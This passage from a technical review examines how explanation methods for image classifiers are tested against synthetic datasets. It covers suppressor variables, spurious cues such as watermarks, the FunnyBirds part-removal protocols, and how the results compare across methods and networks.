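The results differ most clearly for the plain gradient, which had the best recall on the cells but came eighth of eleven in mass accuracy on CLEVR. The five-band score rewards moderate relevance across the whole cell, which a blurred halo provides, while mass accuracy penalises any relevance outside the target. Target size also matters, since the gradient's mass accuracy is 36 points behind LRP's across all CLEVR objects but only 9 points behind, at 82%, on large ones.

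The way each study combined colour channels could explain another part of the disagreement. Tjoa and Guan added the signed channel values for every method, which hurt Guided Grad-CAM and DeepLift. Arras and colleagues used the best-scoring combination for each method, and none of those combinations let positive and negative values cancel.

LRP has the strongest result of any method in these tests, but that result comes from one network and one kind of scene. The flower results and the comparison by Domeniconi and colleagues don't include LRP. Tjoa and Guan also left it out, noting that an older form of LRP is equivalent to Gradient × Input or DeepLift under certain conditions. That older form uses the rule that did very poorly on CLEVR, so their DeepLift results don't show how well the most successful version of LRP would do in their tests. Running LRP on the flower images, with flowers and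 stems scored separately, would show whether it also does best with an ordinary classifier and a thin part.

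## Does the network use the feature that the designer chose?

All the scores in these tests treat the designer's mask as the right answer. The mask marks the data-based ground truth, meaning the features that determine the label in the process that generated the images. An explanation method is supposed to find the model-based ground truth, meaning the features that influence the trained network's output. These can differ. For example, the output of an untrained network with random weights has no special connection to the flower, but the mask still covers it.

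| The network uses | The heatmap marks | Score against the mask | Is the heatmap correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the flower | the flower | high | yes |
| the flower | the background | low | no |
| the background | the background | low | yes |
| the background | the flower | high | no |

An explanation's overlap with the mask is a misleading score whenever the network uses the background. The tests therefore depend on the argument that an accurate network must use the discriminative feature if that feature alone determines the label. Relevance should then fall on the feature's region, and overlap with the mask should measure the quality of the explanation. DFKI notes on its survey page that synthetic datasets should ideally allow only one valid way to reach the answer, but don't always do so.

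### Cues outside the feature

Rendered images can differ between classes in ways that nobody planned. Suppose a designer renders each class in a separate session, and the background in one session comes out one grey level lighter. A person would not notice the difference, but a network could use it to recognise that class from any corner of the image. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the background would then score close to zero.

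File compression can also leak information. JPEG usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness, so a red flower can leave a trace of red in the pixels just outside it. This leak is fairly harmless because it stays next to the flower, where a slightly wider mask would include it.

Cutting and pasting objects can leave a more serious trace. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) discusses an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background matched the class perfectly. Its designers concluded that a correct heatmap should mark only the background. But cutting a dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole, so the background still reveals the dog. Zhou and colleagues also found that a network trained on this dataset could be accurate on the animal alone, on the background alone, and on both together, so high accuracy didn't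 show what a correct heatmap should mark.

The usual remedy is to choose the background, lighting and camera position at random for every image, independently of the class. This makes small accidental differences between the classes almost harmless. If each of two classes has a fixed background and the two backgrounds differ by one grey level, a network can reach 100% accuracy from the background alone. If the designer instead picks each background at random from 50 grey levels, and the range for one class is accidentally one level higher, the two classes still share 49 levels and the network can reach only 51% accuracy from the background.

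A designer can also check for leaks by covering the feature with a flat colour and training a new network on the covered images. In single-6c, the covered area has the same shape for all six colours, so an accuracy clearly above 17% would reveal a leak. In double-12c the limit is again 17%, because the covered area shows only which part carried the paint.

### Making the planted feature necessary

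In altered photographs, the planted feature competes with natural ones. If a designer adds a watermark to every X-ray that shows cancer, a network may learn the watermark, the tumour or both, and its accuracy won't show which. Zhou and colleagues solve this problem by making the natural features unreliable:

1. They take photographs from two classes, keep each label with probability $r$, and flip it otherwise.
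2. They alter the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image that is now positive.
3. They train a network on the altered images and compare its accuracy with the best that it could achieve without the watermark.

A network that ignores the watermark can at best recognise the original class. Answering with that class is right in a fraction $r$ of the images, and answering with the opposite class is right in the rest. The limit is therefore

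$$p^* = \max(r,\ 1-r)$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the natural features are worthless and the limit is 50%. If $r$ is 0.9, the limit is 90%. A network can exceed the limit by luck on a small test set, but Zhou and colleagues show how to calculate the risk. The probability that a network at the limit gets at least a fraction $p$ of $N$ test images right is

$$\sum_{k=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{k} (p^*)^k (1-p^*)^{N-k}$$

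If the limit is 90%, the probability of scoring at least 95% on 200 test images is about 0.8%. The probability is practically zero if the limit is 50%.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to pairs of bird species that networks easily confuse, with 1,200 photographs per species. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with $r$ = 0.5, each on one of five alterations: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted hues or a stripe of noise. In 70% of the runs, accuracy on new images was above 95%. For these networks, nearly all the relevance should lie in the region that the alteration can affect, even in unaltered images, because the absence of a watermark is also evidence.

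None of the five explanation methods consistently came close. The best was SHAP, which estimates how much each pixel adds to the score on average when combined with different sets of other pixels. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP put 69% of its relevance there, compared with 40% for a constant heatmap. The methods often did better when the evidence was a watermark's presence than when it was a watermark's absence. Relevance should have moved into the region as the networks became more accurate during training, but it did so consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, although people most need explanations for inconspicuous cues.

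When $r$ is above 0.5, a network may reasonably use both the watermark and the bird. Zhou and colleagues calculate how much credit each should get with Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features. For a perfect network, adding the watermark first raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and adding it after the bird raises accuracy from at most $r$ to 100%. The watermark's share of the credit is therefore at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% if $r$ is 0.8. Its share of the relevance should fall as $r$ rises, and with SHAP it did. For the other four alterations, not even SHAP showed this trend.

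Accuracy above the limit proves that a network uses the planted feature, but not that it ignores everything else. A network trained on random labels may memorise some training photographs, and a bird's plumage may then shift the network's score without changing many of its answers. Zhou and colleagues consider such distractions small, because the networks made errors on at most 5% of the images. But a feature can influence the score without causing errors, so demanding a share of 100% is a little too strict. This seems unlikely to explain a shortfall of 31 percentage points.

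The flowers of single-6c need no relabelling because only their colour predicts the class. In double-12c, the unpainted part can also be evidence of the class, so there is a weaker guarantee that the network uses the chosen feature.

### Useful pixels that carry no information about the class

A network that uses the flower may also need pixels elsewhere, even if those pixels carry no information about the class by themselves. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, illustrate it with two inputs:

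$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

Here $y$ is the class, either −1 or 1, and $n$ is random noise that doesn't depend on the class. The input $x_2$ is useless alone, because it has the same distribution in both classes. The input $x_1$ is informative but noisy. A value of 0.4 could mean that $y$ is 1 and $n$ is −0.6, or that $y$ is −1 and $n$ is 1.4. The value of $x_2$ distinguishes these two cases, because it reveals $n$.

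A linear rule with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ computes

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = w_1y + (w_1+w_2)\,n$$

The noise disappears only if $w_2 = -w_1$, so the best rule is $x_1 - x_2$, which always equals $y$. If $n$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the sign of $x_1$ alone gives the right class only 84% of the time.

So the input that has nothing to do with the class gets as much weight as the informative one. It can even get more. If the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$, the weights that Wilming and colleagues derive have the ratio

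$$\left|\frac{w_2}{w_1}\right| = |c|\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

If the noise in $x_2$ is a third as strong as the noise in $x_1$, and the correlation between the two noises is 0.9, the weight of $x_2$ is 2.7 times as large as the weight of $x_1$.

Considering the two inputs together resolves the paradox. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) explains that $x_2$ is independent of $y$ but becomes dependent on it given $x_1$. *cc-Shapley* (2026) relates this to collider bias, which arises when two unrelated causes have a common effect. Here $y$ and $n$ both influence $x_1$, so once $x_1$ is known, learning either one reveals the other.

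Many explanation methods give the suppressor relevance. For this rule, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies each input by its weight. If $y$ is 1 and $n$ is 2, $x_1$ gets a relevance of 3 and $x_2$ gets −2, so 40% of the absolute relevance goes to the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues also derive non-zero relevance for the plain gradient, LIME, SHAP and a simple deletion test. The methods that gave $x_2$ exactly zero relevance all used statistics of the training data. One of them calculates the covariance between each input and the output. Since the output is $y$, the covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

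On a flower, $x_1$ could be a pixel on the petals and $x_2$ a pixel on the unpainted stem. A camera records roughly the strength of the light multiplied by the share that the surface reflects. Suppose that dark petals reflect 40% of the light and pale ones 60%, and that the lamp's strength is set at random to 100 or 150. A petal value of 60 can then mean a dark petal in strong light or a pale petal in weak light. A network that uses only the petals has to guess in half the images, so its accuracy is at most 75%.

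The stem resolves this. If it always reflects 30% of the light, its value is 45 in strong light and 30 in weak light. Dividing the petal value by the stem value then gives 1.33 for dark petals and 2 for pale ones in either light. (Taking logarithms turns this division into the subtraction $x_1 - x_2$.) On average, the stem looks the same in both classes, but a network needs it to reach 100% accuracy.

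In single-6c, the designers changed only the flower's colour and left the lighting alone, so a network has little reason to use the stem as a suppressor. But randomising the lighting to remove accidental cues turns the stem into a suppressor, which can make the mask incomplete.

### Suppressors in XAI-TRIS

Clark and colleagues built suppressors into XAI-TRIS, their tetromino images, on purpose. They combined four tasks with three backgrounds, which gives twelve datasets of 40,000 images each. In three of the tasks, an image is a weighted sum:

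$$x = \alpha \cdot \text{shape} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{background}$$

In the fourth task, the shape instead changes the strength of the background. The background is independent noise at every pixel, noise blurred with a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, or a photograph from ImageNet. Blurring creates suppressors because a pixel just outside the tetromino then has nearly the same noise as its neighbour inside, so subtracting one from the other leaves little except the shape.

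The accuracies suggest that the classifiers used this. In the simplest task, a linear classifier reached 89.7% with independent noise and 100% with blurred noise, even though the shape was fainter in the blurred images ($\alpha$ was 0.02 instead of 0.03).

Clark and colleagues applied 16 explanation methods to linear, fully connected and convolutional classifiers. They measured mass accuracy and the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to move the relevance to match the mask. In most cases, explanations scored worse with blurred noise than with independent noise. This effect on mass accuracy was strongest when the tetrominoes moved and rotated. No method was best overall, and classifiers with similar accuracy could produce very different heatmaps. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, designed partly to handle suppressors, did well in the linear task but less well in most of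 the others.

A Laplace filter, which detects edges without using the classifier, beat nearly all the methods on blurred backgrounds in two of the four tasks. The tetromino's edges are the sharpest ones in a blurred image, which helps explain this result.

The lower scores for blurred noise are harder to interpret. Clark and colleagues counted all relevance outside the tetromino as wrong, but they did not measure how strongly each classifier relied on the surrounding pixels, so some of that relevance may have been correct.

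### An error or a faithful report?

Clark and colleagues regard relevance assigned to a suppressor as an error. They require an important feature to be statistically associated with the class, or connected to it by construction, because they believe people usually expect this of a feature described as important. Wilming and colleagues give the example of a pathologist who may draw false conclusions about a disease if a heatmap of a tissue sample highlights tissue unrelated to it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* also treats such relevance as a fault to be reduced.

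On the opposite view, the relevance is faithful to the network, which subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$, so its output changes whenever $x_2$ changes. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, argue that the only valid ground truth for an explanation is the set of locations that the model used for the prediction. If the model used water to identify a boat, the heatmap should mark the water. In the lamp example, a heatmap that omitted the stem would hide why the network fails when someone crops the stem out.

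The disagreement is mostly about what the heatmap should show. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) similarly argues that, for correlated features in general, whether a change in importance is a distortion depends on the purpose of the measure. A pathologist who wants to learn about a disease needs features that are associated with it, while an engineer who wants to know when a network will fail needs everything the network relies on.

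For tests of faithfulness, the engineer's question is the right one, so relevance on a suppressor isn't necessarily a mistake. Zhou and colleagues suggest that relying on any feature independent of the label harms performance. This is true of their example, a white border added to random images, because the border reveals nothing about the rest of the picture, but not of the stem in the lamp example.

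A designer can avoid the dispute by keeping the lighting constant or by reporting relevance separately for the flower, the stem and the background. If the lighting is random, relevance on the stem would need further investigation. Relevance on the background would still be suspicious if the background reveals neither the class nor the lighting.

### Relevance that follows brightness

Suppressors can't explain all the relevance that falls in the wrong place. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), three of whom also created XAI-TRIS, trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In a second, half of each had it, and in a third, none did.

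Networks trained on the first version ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time, but this fell to 79% when the watermark no longer predicted the class. Networks trained on the second version scored about 89% on all three sets of test images, so they had learned not to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog.

The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues tested deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, a variant of SHAP and two variants of LRP. However the network was trained, pixels in the watermarked area typically got about twice the average relevance when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. In a comparison of the first two versions, whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2% to 3%.

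The researchers then reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and trained new networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate. But SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less relevance when the watermark was present, apparently because these methods responded to large input values. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still highlighted the watermark, which suggests they responded more to its edges.

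This is a serious problem for the flower tests, because a brightly painted flower may stand out whether or not the network uses it. A high score could come from the paint's brightness. But the study doesn't prove that all the relevance on irrelevant watermarks was wrong. A network may use the watermark as a suppressor to recover the picture underneath, and a watermark may disrupt a network trained without them. The performance of such networks fell from 90% to 87% when half the test images had a watermark. To settle this, the researchers would have to compare the relevance in each image with how much the network's output changes when the watermark is removed.

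### What the overlap measures

Draelos and Carin argue against evaluating explanation methods by how much their explanations overlap with an object, measured as intersection over union (IoU), because a low IoU may mean that the model used something other than the object. In their view, IoU can be used to evaluate a model if the explanation method is known to be faithful.

Their own method, HiResCAM, illustrates the point. Instead of averaging the gradient over each activation map, as Grad-CAM does, it multiplies each entry $A^k_{ij}$ by its own gradient:

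$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

If only one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the values $H^c_{ij}$ add up to the class score $y^c$, apart from a constant, so each value is exactly the contribution of one grid position to the score. Grad-CAM's values are not guaranteed to do this, because it averages the gradients of different positions.

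On photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, however, Grad-CAM had a higher average IoU with the outlined objects than HiResCAM, at 31.8% to 29.1% on a ResNet-34 network and 29.4% to 28.9% on a DenseNet-121 network. Human judges also found Grad-CAM's highlighted areas larger and more focused on the object for most classes. The less faithful method scored better, probably because it spreads relevance over more of the object.

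The proof shows only how much each position in the last grid contributed, and each position combines information from a large area of the input. It doesn't show which pixels in that area mattered, so it can't replace a test with a small painted part.

Controlled images weaken the objection but don't remove it. In a photograph, a network may identify a boat entirely from the water. In single-6c, an accurate network must use the flower to identify the class, so a heatmap with no relevance on the flower must be wrong. But the network may use only part of the flower. IoU then still favours methods that fill whole objects, even when all the methods explain the same network, while mass accuracy avoids this bias.

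Researchers can be more certain which feature a classifier uses if they design the classifier as well as the images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe a generator of transparent image classifiers by Guidotti (2021). These classifiers decide by searching for a fixed pattern, so the evidence they use is known exactly. *AttributionLab* (2023) also uses a fully synthetic setting, which it compares to a controlled laboratory for testing methods before using them elsewhere. However, a method that works on a hand-built classifier may fail on a trained network, whose calculations are usually much messier.

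### Recolouring the parts

A designer who has the 3D model can also test a trained network directly by rendering new pictures with different colours and recording its outputs. Suppose, for illustration, that the stem is ordinarily green and the flower ordinarily white, and that a network trained on double-12c is given a picture of a red flower on a green stem. The network might detect which part is red. Or it might detect only which colours are present, having learned that red with green means a red flower and red with white means a red stem. Both methods are perfectly accurate on the original dataset.

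| Change to the picture | Answer if the network recognises the part | Answer if it only lists the colours |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the flower blue | blue flower | blue flower |
| Swap the colours of flower and stem | red stem | red flower |
| Paint the stem white | red flower | red stem |

Painting the flower blue doesn't distinguish the two networks, but the other changes do. Changing the image in this way can also reveal a suppressor. In the lamp example, a petal value of 60 and a stem value of 45 mean a dark petal. If the designer lowers the stem value to 30 and leaves the petal unchanged, a network that uses the stem to estimate the light will switch its answer to "pale".

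These checks help to decide whether relevance on the stem is correct. If recolouring the stem changes the class score, the network uses the stem and the mask should include it. If the score stays the same for many stem colours, relevance on the stem is probably an error. A network may have two cues that are each sufficient for its answer. Changing one may then leave the answer unchanged, so the score is more informative than the answer alone, and the designer should also change both cues together.

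The altered pictures contain combinations absent from the training data, such as a green flower on a red stem, so the network may respond to them differently than to ordinary pictures. Deleting pixels causes a more severe version of this problem, since an altered picture still shows a complete plant in familiar colours.

Whole test sets can also show whether a network uses the chosen feature. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. Networks trained on these images scored 97%, by the same measure as for the cats and dogs, when the link between lightness and class held, but 64% when lightness no longer depended on class. The drop shows that the networks relied heavily on lightness, but it doesn't show how much lightness mattered in any one picture.

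### Requirements in the 2026 review

In their review of 16 image datasets, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues mention only one condition for a designed answer to be valid, which is that the network must be highly accurate. They mention it to explain why, surprisingly, networks designed to be interpretable did not get the best explanation scores in one of the tests. High accuracy is clearly necessary, but the network that only lists colours would also be highly accurate.

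They found that the best explanation method differed between datasets, although some methods never came first. They therefore call for a single framework that combines the existing approaches. The datasets also define the right answer differently. Twelve, including an8Flower, rest on the assumption that relevance belongs on the element that determines the class. Three set the importance of each element in advance, for example by training a network to reproduce a formula with known weights. Only one derives the importance of each part from the trained network itself, by changing the image and measuring how the output changes.

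## Measuring the importance of parts by removing them

A designer who can render a bird without its beak can measure how much a trained network relies on the beak, instead of inferring it from the rule that defines the classes. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, built a dataset for this purpose. (Two of the three later worked on *What is Missing?*.) The importance of part $j$ is the drop in the network's score for a class when the part disappears from the scene:

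$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class score before the softmax, and $x \setminus S_j$ is the same scene without part $j$. This ground truth is based on the model, so if a network doesn't use the beak, the beak's importance is zero, and a heatmap that highlights it is wrong.

### Birds made from five parts

Hesse and colleagues designed 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. The parts differ in shape, colour or both, and can be combined into 2,592 different birds, from which they drew 50 at random as the classes. For each image, the rendering program adds the five parts of the class to the same neutral body, scatters random objects in the background, and varies the lighting and the viewpoint. There are 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

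The parts are as small as possible, but each has an everyday name and is attached directly to the body, so no part is left hanging in the air when another is removed.

To avoid the unfamiliar pictures that pixel deletion produces, the researchers removed zero to five random parts from each bird in half of the training images. A bird without a tail may fit several classes, so they trained the networks to give equal probability to every class that has all the remaining parts. They also checked that networks could do no better than chance on birds with no parts, which means the background doesn't reveal the class.

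Hesse and colleagues kept their scenes cartoon-like because using real photographs as backgrounds and adding textures to the parts hardly changed the scores. The networks learned to ignore both. This is some evidence that the results don't depend on the cartoon style, but it is weaker evidence about photographs in which the background helps identify the object, as water does for a boat.

### From an explanation to part scores

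Explanations come in forms that are hard to compare. Some are heatmaps, while others are prototypes, which are patches of training images that resemble patches of the test image. Hesse and colleagues translate each explanation into two simpler things, a score $PI$ for the importance of each part and a set $P$ of the parts that count as important:

- For a heatmap, $PI$ is the sum of the relevance inside the part's mask, which they widen slightly to include the edges. A part belongs to $P$ if its sum exceeds $t$ percent of the total relevance.
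- For LIME, which they use only to select or reject pixels, a part belongs to $P$ if the explanation selects at least $t$ percent of its pixels. $PI$ has no definition.
- For prototypes, the box around each matched patch gets the patch's similarity to the prototype, multiplied by the prototype's weight for the class. $PI$ adds up these values, and $P$ contains the parts that the boxes cover to at least $t$ percent.

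A program picks the threshold $t$ that best balances missing parts against surplus ones. The researchers acknowledge that there may be no single correct translation and advise caution when comparing different types of explanation.

Adding up relevance within each part favours large parts. A constant heatmap would rank the wings above the eyes because they cover more pixels, and if large parts also matter more to the network, this heatmap could score fairly well. The published results don't include this baseline.

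### The six protocols

In the formulas below, $P_n$ is the set of parts the explanation marks in image $n$, $c(x)$ is the class the network predicts for $x$, and square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

1. The controlled synthetic data check compares $P_n$ with the sets of parts $A_{n,i}$ that are enough to identify the class. It uses the set that fits best and leaves out images that the network misclassifies:

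$$\mathrm{CSDC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \max_i \frac{|P_n \cap A_{n,i}|}{|A_{n,i}|}$$

2. The preservation check keeps only the marked parts, which gives the image $x'_n$. The prediction should stay the same:

$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n [\,c(x'_n) = c(x_n)\,]$$

3. The deletion check removes all the marked parts, which gives $x''_n$. The prediction should change:

$$\mathrm{DC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n [\,c(x''_n) \neq c(x_n)\,]$$

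4. Distractibility penalises surplus parts. $U_n$ contains every part and background object whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%:

$$\mathrm{D} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{|P_n \cap U_n|}{|U_n|}$$

5. Single deletion compares the explanation's ranking of the five parts with the ranking by measured importance, using Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_n \rho(PI_n, g_n)$$

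6. Target sensitivity uses two other classes, $a$ and $b$, that each share two parts with the bird in the image, with no part in common between the pairs. If the bird has the beak and tail of $a$ and the wings and feet of $b$, the beak and tail should get more relevance when the heatmap explains the score for $a$ than when it explains the score for $b$, and vice versa. With $PI'$ for the two parts shared with $a$ and $PI''$ for those shared with $b$:

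$$\mathrm{TS} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_n \big([\,PI'_n(a) > PI'_n(b)\,] + [\,PI''_n(a) < PI''_n(b)\,]\big)$$

The completeness of the explanation is the mean of D and the average of the first three scores. SD is its correctness and TS is its contrastivity. The overall score is the mean of completeness, correctness and contrastivity.

An explanation that marked every bird part and every background object would score nearly perfectly in the first three protocols but zero in the fourth, so its completeness would be about 0.5. Chance level for correctness is also 0.5, which corresponds to a rank correlation of zero, so a correctness of 0.6 means a correlation of only 0.2. Random heatmaps get a target sensitivity of 0.5. A method that produces the same heatmap for every class gets 0, and single-6c can't detect such a method.

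The 5% rule in the fourth protocol is somewhat arbitrary. Adding 10 to all fifty class scores wouldn't change any prediction, but it would make every drop a smaller percentage of the score and move more parts into $U_n$.

### Results for 24 combinations

Hesse and colleagues tested six general methods on three networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16). They also tested two methods made for transformers and four networks designed to be interpretable, for a total of 24 combinations. Every network classified at least 94% of the test birds correctly. The table shows five of the six general methods.

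| Method | Overall, VGG16 | Overall, ResNet-50 | Overall, ViT-B/16 | Correctness, VGG16 | Correctness, ResNet-50 | Correctness, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
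| Gradient × Input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The sixth, LIME, was about as complete as Integrated Gradients. Its overall score of about 0.3 means little, because it includes zeros for the two scores that are undefined for LIME.

Integrated Gradients had the best average among the general methods because it marked the right set of parts and responded strongly to the class, with a contrastivity between 0.91 and 0.98. It ranked the parts less well than RISE and Grad-CAM, with an average correctness of 0.64 compared with 0.69 and 0.67. Taking absolute values lowered its contrastivity on ResNet-50 from 0.98 to 0.86, probably because negative relevance helps to show which parts don't belong to a class.

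Grad-CAM performed much better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50. This may be partly because ResNet-50's last convolutional grid is half as fine, and a coarse grid can't separate an eye from a beak. Every general method gave better results on VGG16 than on ResNet-50.

BagNet scored highest of the combinations, with 0.90 overall and 0.76 for correctness. BagNet is a network that classifies small patches of the image separately and combines the results, so its heatmap shows how much each patch contributed. A version of LRP for transformers came second, with 0.86.

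Repeating the training changed the overall scores by at most 0.04 in the cases the researchers checked, and using 2,500 test images instead of 500 changed them by less than 0.01. Scores on individual protocols were less stable. On ViT-B/16, the preservation and deletion scores changed by more than 0.1 between training runs, so small differences on that network mean little.

Hesse and colleagues identify correctness as a weakness of all the methods they examined. They suggest that the methods find the important areas but can't reliably show how important each one is, or that a heatmap is too simple a description of the network.

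### Prototypes and swapped patches

ProtoPNet scored lowest among the combinations that allow all six protocols, at 0.48. Its correctness of 0.24 corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, so the higher its explanations rated a part, the less removing that part tended to matter.

Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had matched with a prototype. Only 51% touched a part that also appears in the prototype, such as a beak in both. About 26% touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% covered four or five parts at once. The 51% figure probably overstates how well ProtoPNet matches parts, because a patch that covers nearly the whole bird will share a part with almost any prototype.

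These counts don't show that ProtoPNet classifies images by something other than their similarity to its prototypes. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, argue that the reasoning of such a network is correct by design, because it does classify by that similarity. But drawing the prototype as a patch of an image can go wrong. A misplaced box would show mismatched parts even if the network had compared two beaks. They recommend testing this step with synthetic images or by deleting patches, and point to newer methods that locate prototypes more precisely.

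A second check tested counterfactual visual explanations, a method that searches for patches of one bird that change the network's answer when they replace patches of another. Swapping a beak for a beak makes sense to a person, but swapping an eye for a piece of neck is a mismatch. The method produced an average of 1.65 mismatched swaps for birds that differed in a single part and faced the same way, and 2.75 for birds that differed in about four parts. A mismatched swap may still have changed the network's answer, so this check measures whether an explanation makes sense to people, not whether it is faithful.

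### Newer methods on the same birds

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, ran several relatives of Integrated Gradients through the six protocols. Their own method, ERIG, follows the same path from a black image to the real one. At each step $k$, it takes the change in the network's output and divides it among the pixels according to their squared gradients $g_{i,k}^2$:

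$$\mathrm{ERIG}_i = \sum_k \frac{\exp(g_{i,k}^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_{j,k}^2/\tau)}\,\big(f(x_k) - f(x_{k-1})\big)$$

A large $\tau$ gives every pixel nearly the same share, while a small one gives almost everything to the pixels with the steepest gradients. The aim is to stop small, erratic gradients from filling the heatmap with noise. Myana and colleagues found that a $\tau$ of about 3 worked well on several networks.

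The next table gives completeness and contrastivity averaged over the three networks, and correctness for each network. IDGI divides the change in the network's output in proportion to the squared gradients, and Guided IG takes a path that avoids steep gradients.

| Method | Completeness | Contrastivity | Correctness, ResNet-50 | Correctness, VGG16 | Correctness, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
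| ERIG | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| IDGI | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Guided IG | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Blur IG | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

ERIG scores highest on completeness and contrastivity, but correctness has hardly improved. In 2023, Grad-CAM on VGG16 (0.75) and RISE on ViT-B/16 (0.79) already scored higher than any method in this table does on the same networks. Because ERIG tends to give all pixels equal shares, comparing its correctness with that of a constant heatmap would also make it easier to interpret.

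Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, report a correctness of 0.64 on ResNet-50 for a method that assembles its heatmap from named concepts, slightly better than any method in the two tables on that network. But they supplied the five bird parts as the concepts, while a method such as Integrated Gradients has to find the parts in the pixels. They describe their results as state of the art, but their comparison doesn't include Integrated Gradients, which scored higher on ResNet-50 in 2023 for both completeness (0.86 against 0.78 for ConEx) and contrastivity (0.98 against 0.92).

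### Parts that can replace one another

Some of the low correctness may come from the design of the birds rather than the explanation methods, because a network does not need all five parts to recognise a class. The parts can form 2,591 birds other than a given one, and 47 of these have the same tail and wings as the given bird. The 49 other classes are a random sample of the 2,591, so on average 49 × 47 / 2,591 ≈ 0.9 of them share its tail and wings. Only 11 of the possible birds also share its beak, which lowers the average to about 0.2, so three parts are usually enough to identify a class.

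Removing one part leaves four, which are nearly always enough to identify the class. The figures below are averages over random draws of 50 classes, so the actual dataset's figures may differ slightly.

| Missing part | Other classes that fit the remaining four | Classes that are still unique |
|---|---|---|
| Tail | 0.15 | 86% |
| Wings | 0.09 | 91% |
| Beak or feet | 0.06 | 94% |
| Eyes | 0.04 | 96% |

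The training reinforces this. A bird without a tail usually fits only one class, and the networks learned to give that class its full probability. For most birds, an ideal network would therefore give the correct class the same probability with or without the tail. The class score can still fall, because a drop from 12 to 9 barely changes the probability if all the other scores are far lower. But the size of that drop depends on how the network combines its evidence, and removing a single part may lower the score only slightly even if the network uses that part.

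Suppose a network assigns evidence values of 6 to the tail, 6 to the wings, 2 to the beak, 1 to the feet and 0 to the eyes. It adds these values but counts only the larger of the tail and wing values, so the score is 6 + 2 + 1 = 9. The last column divides this score among the parts by their Shapley values.

| Part | Evidence | Drop when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 6 | 0 | 3 |
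| Wings | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Beak | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Feet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eyes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the tail and the wings together lowers the score by 6, but removing either one alone doesn't change it. Single deletion therefore makes them look as unimportant as the eyes. A heatmap that matched the Shapley values would have a rank correlation of −0.23 with the single-deletion score drops and a correctness of 0.39, which is worse than chance.

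The protocols also give conflicting scores here. Distractibility counts the tail and wings as surplus, so an explanation scores best by marking only the beak and feet. But the network would probably still recognise the bird without its beak and feet, and would probably fail to recognise it from those two parts alone, so the same explanation would score poorly in the deletion and preservation checks.

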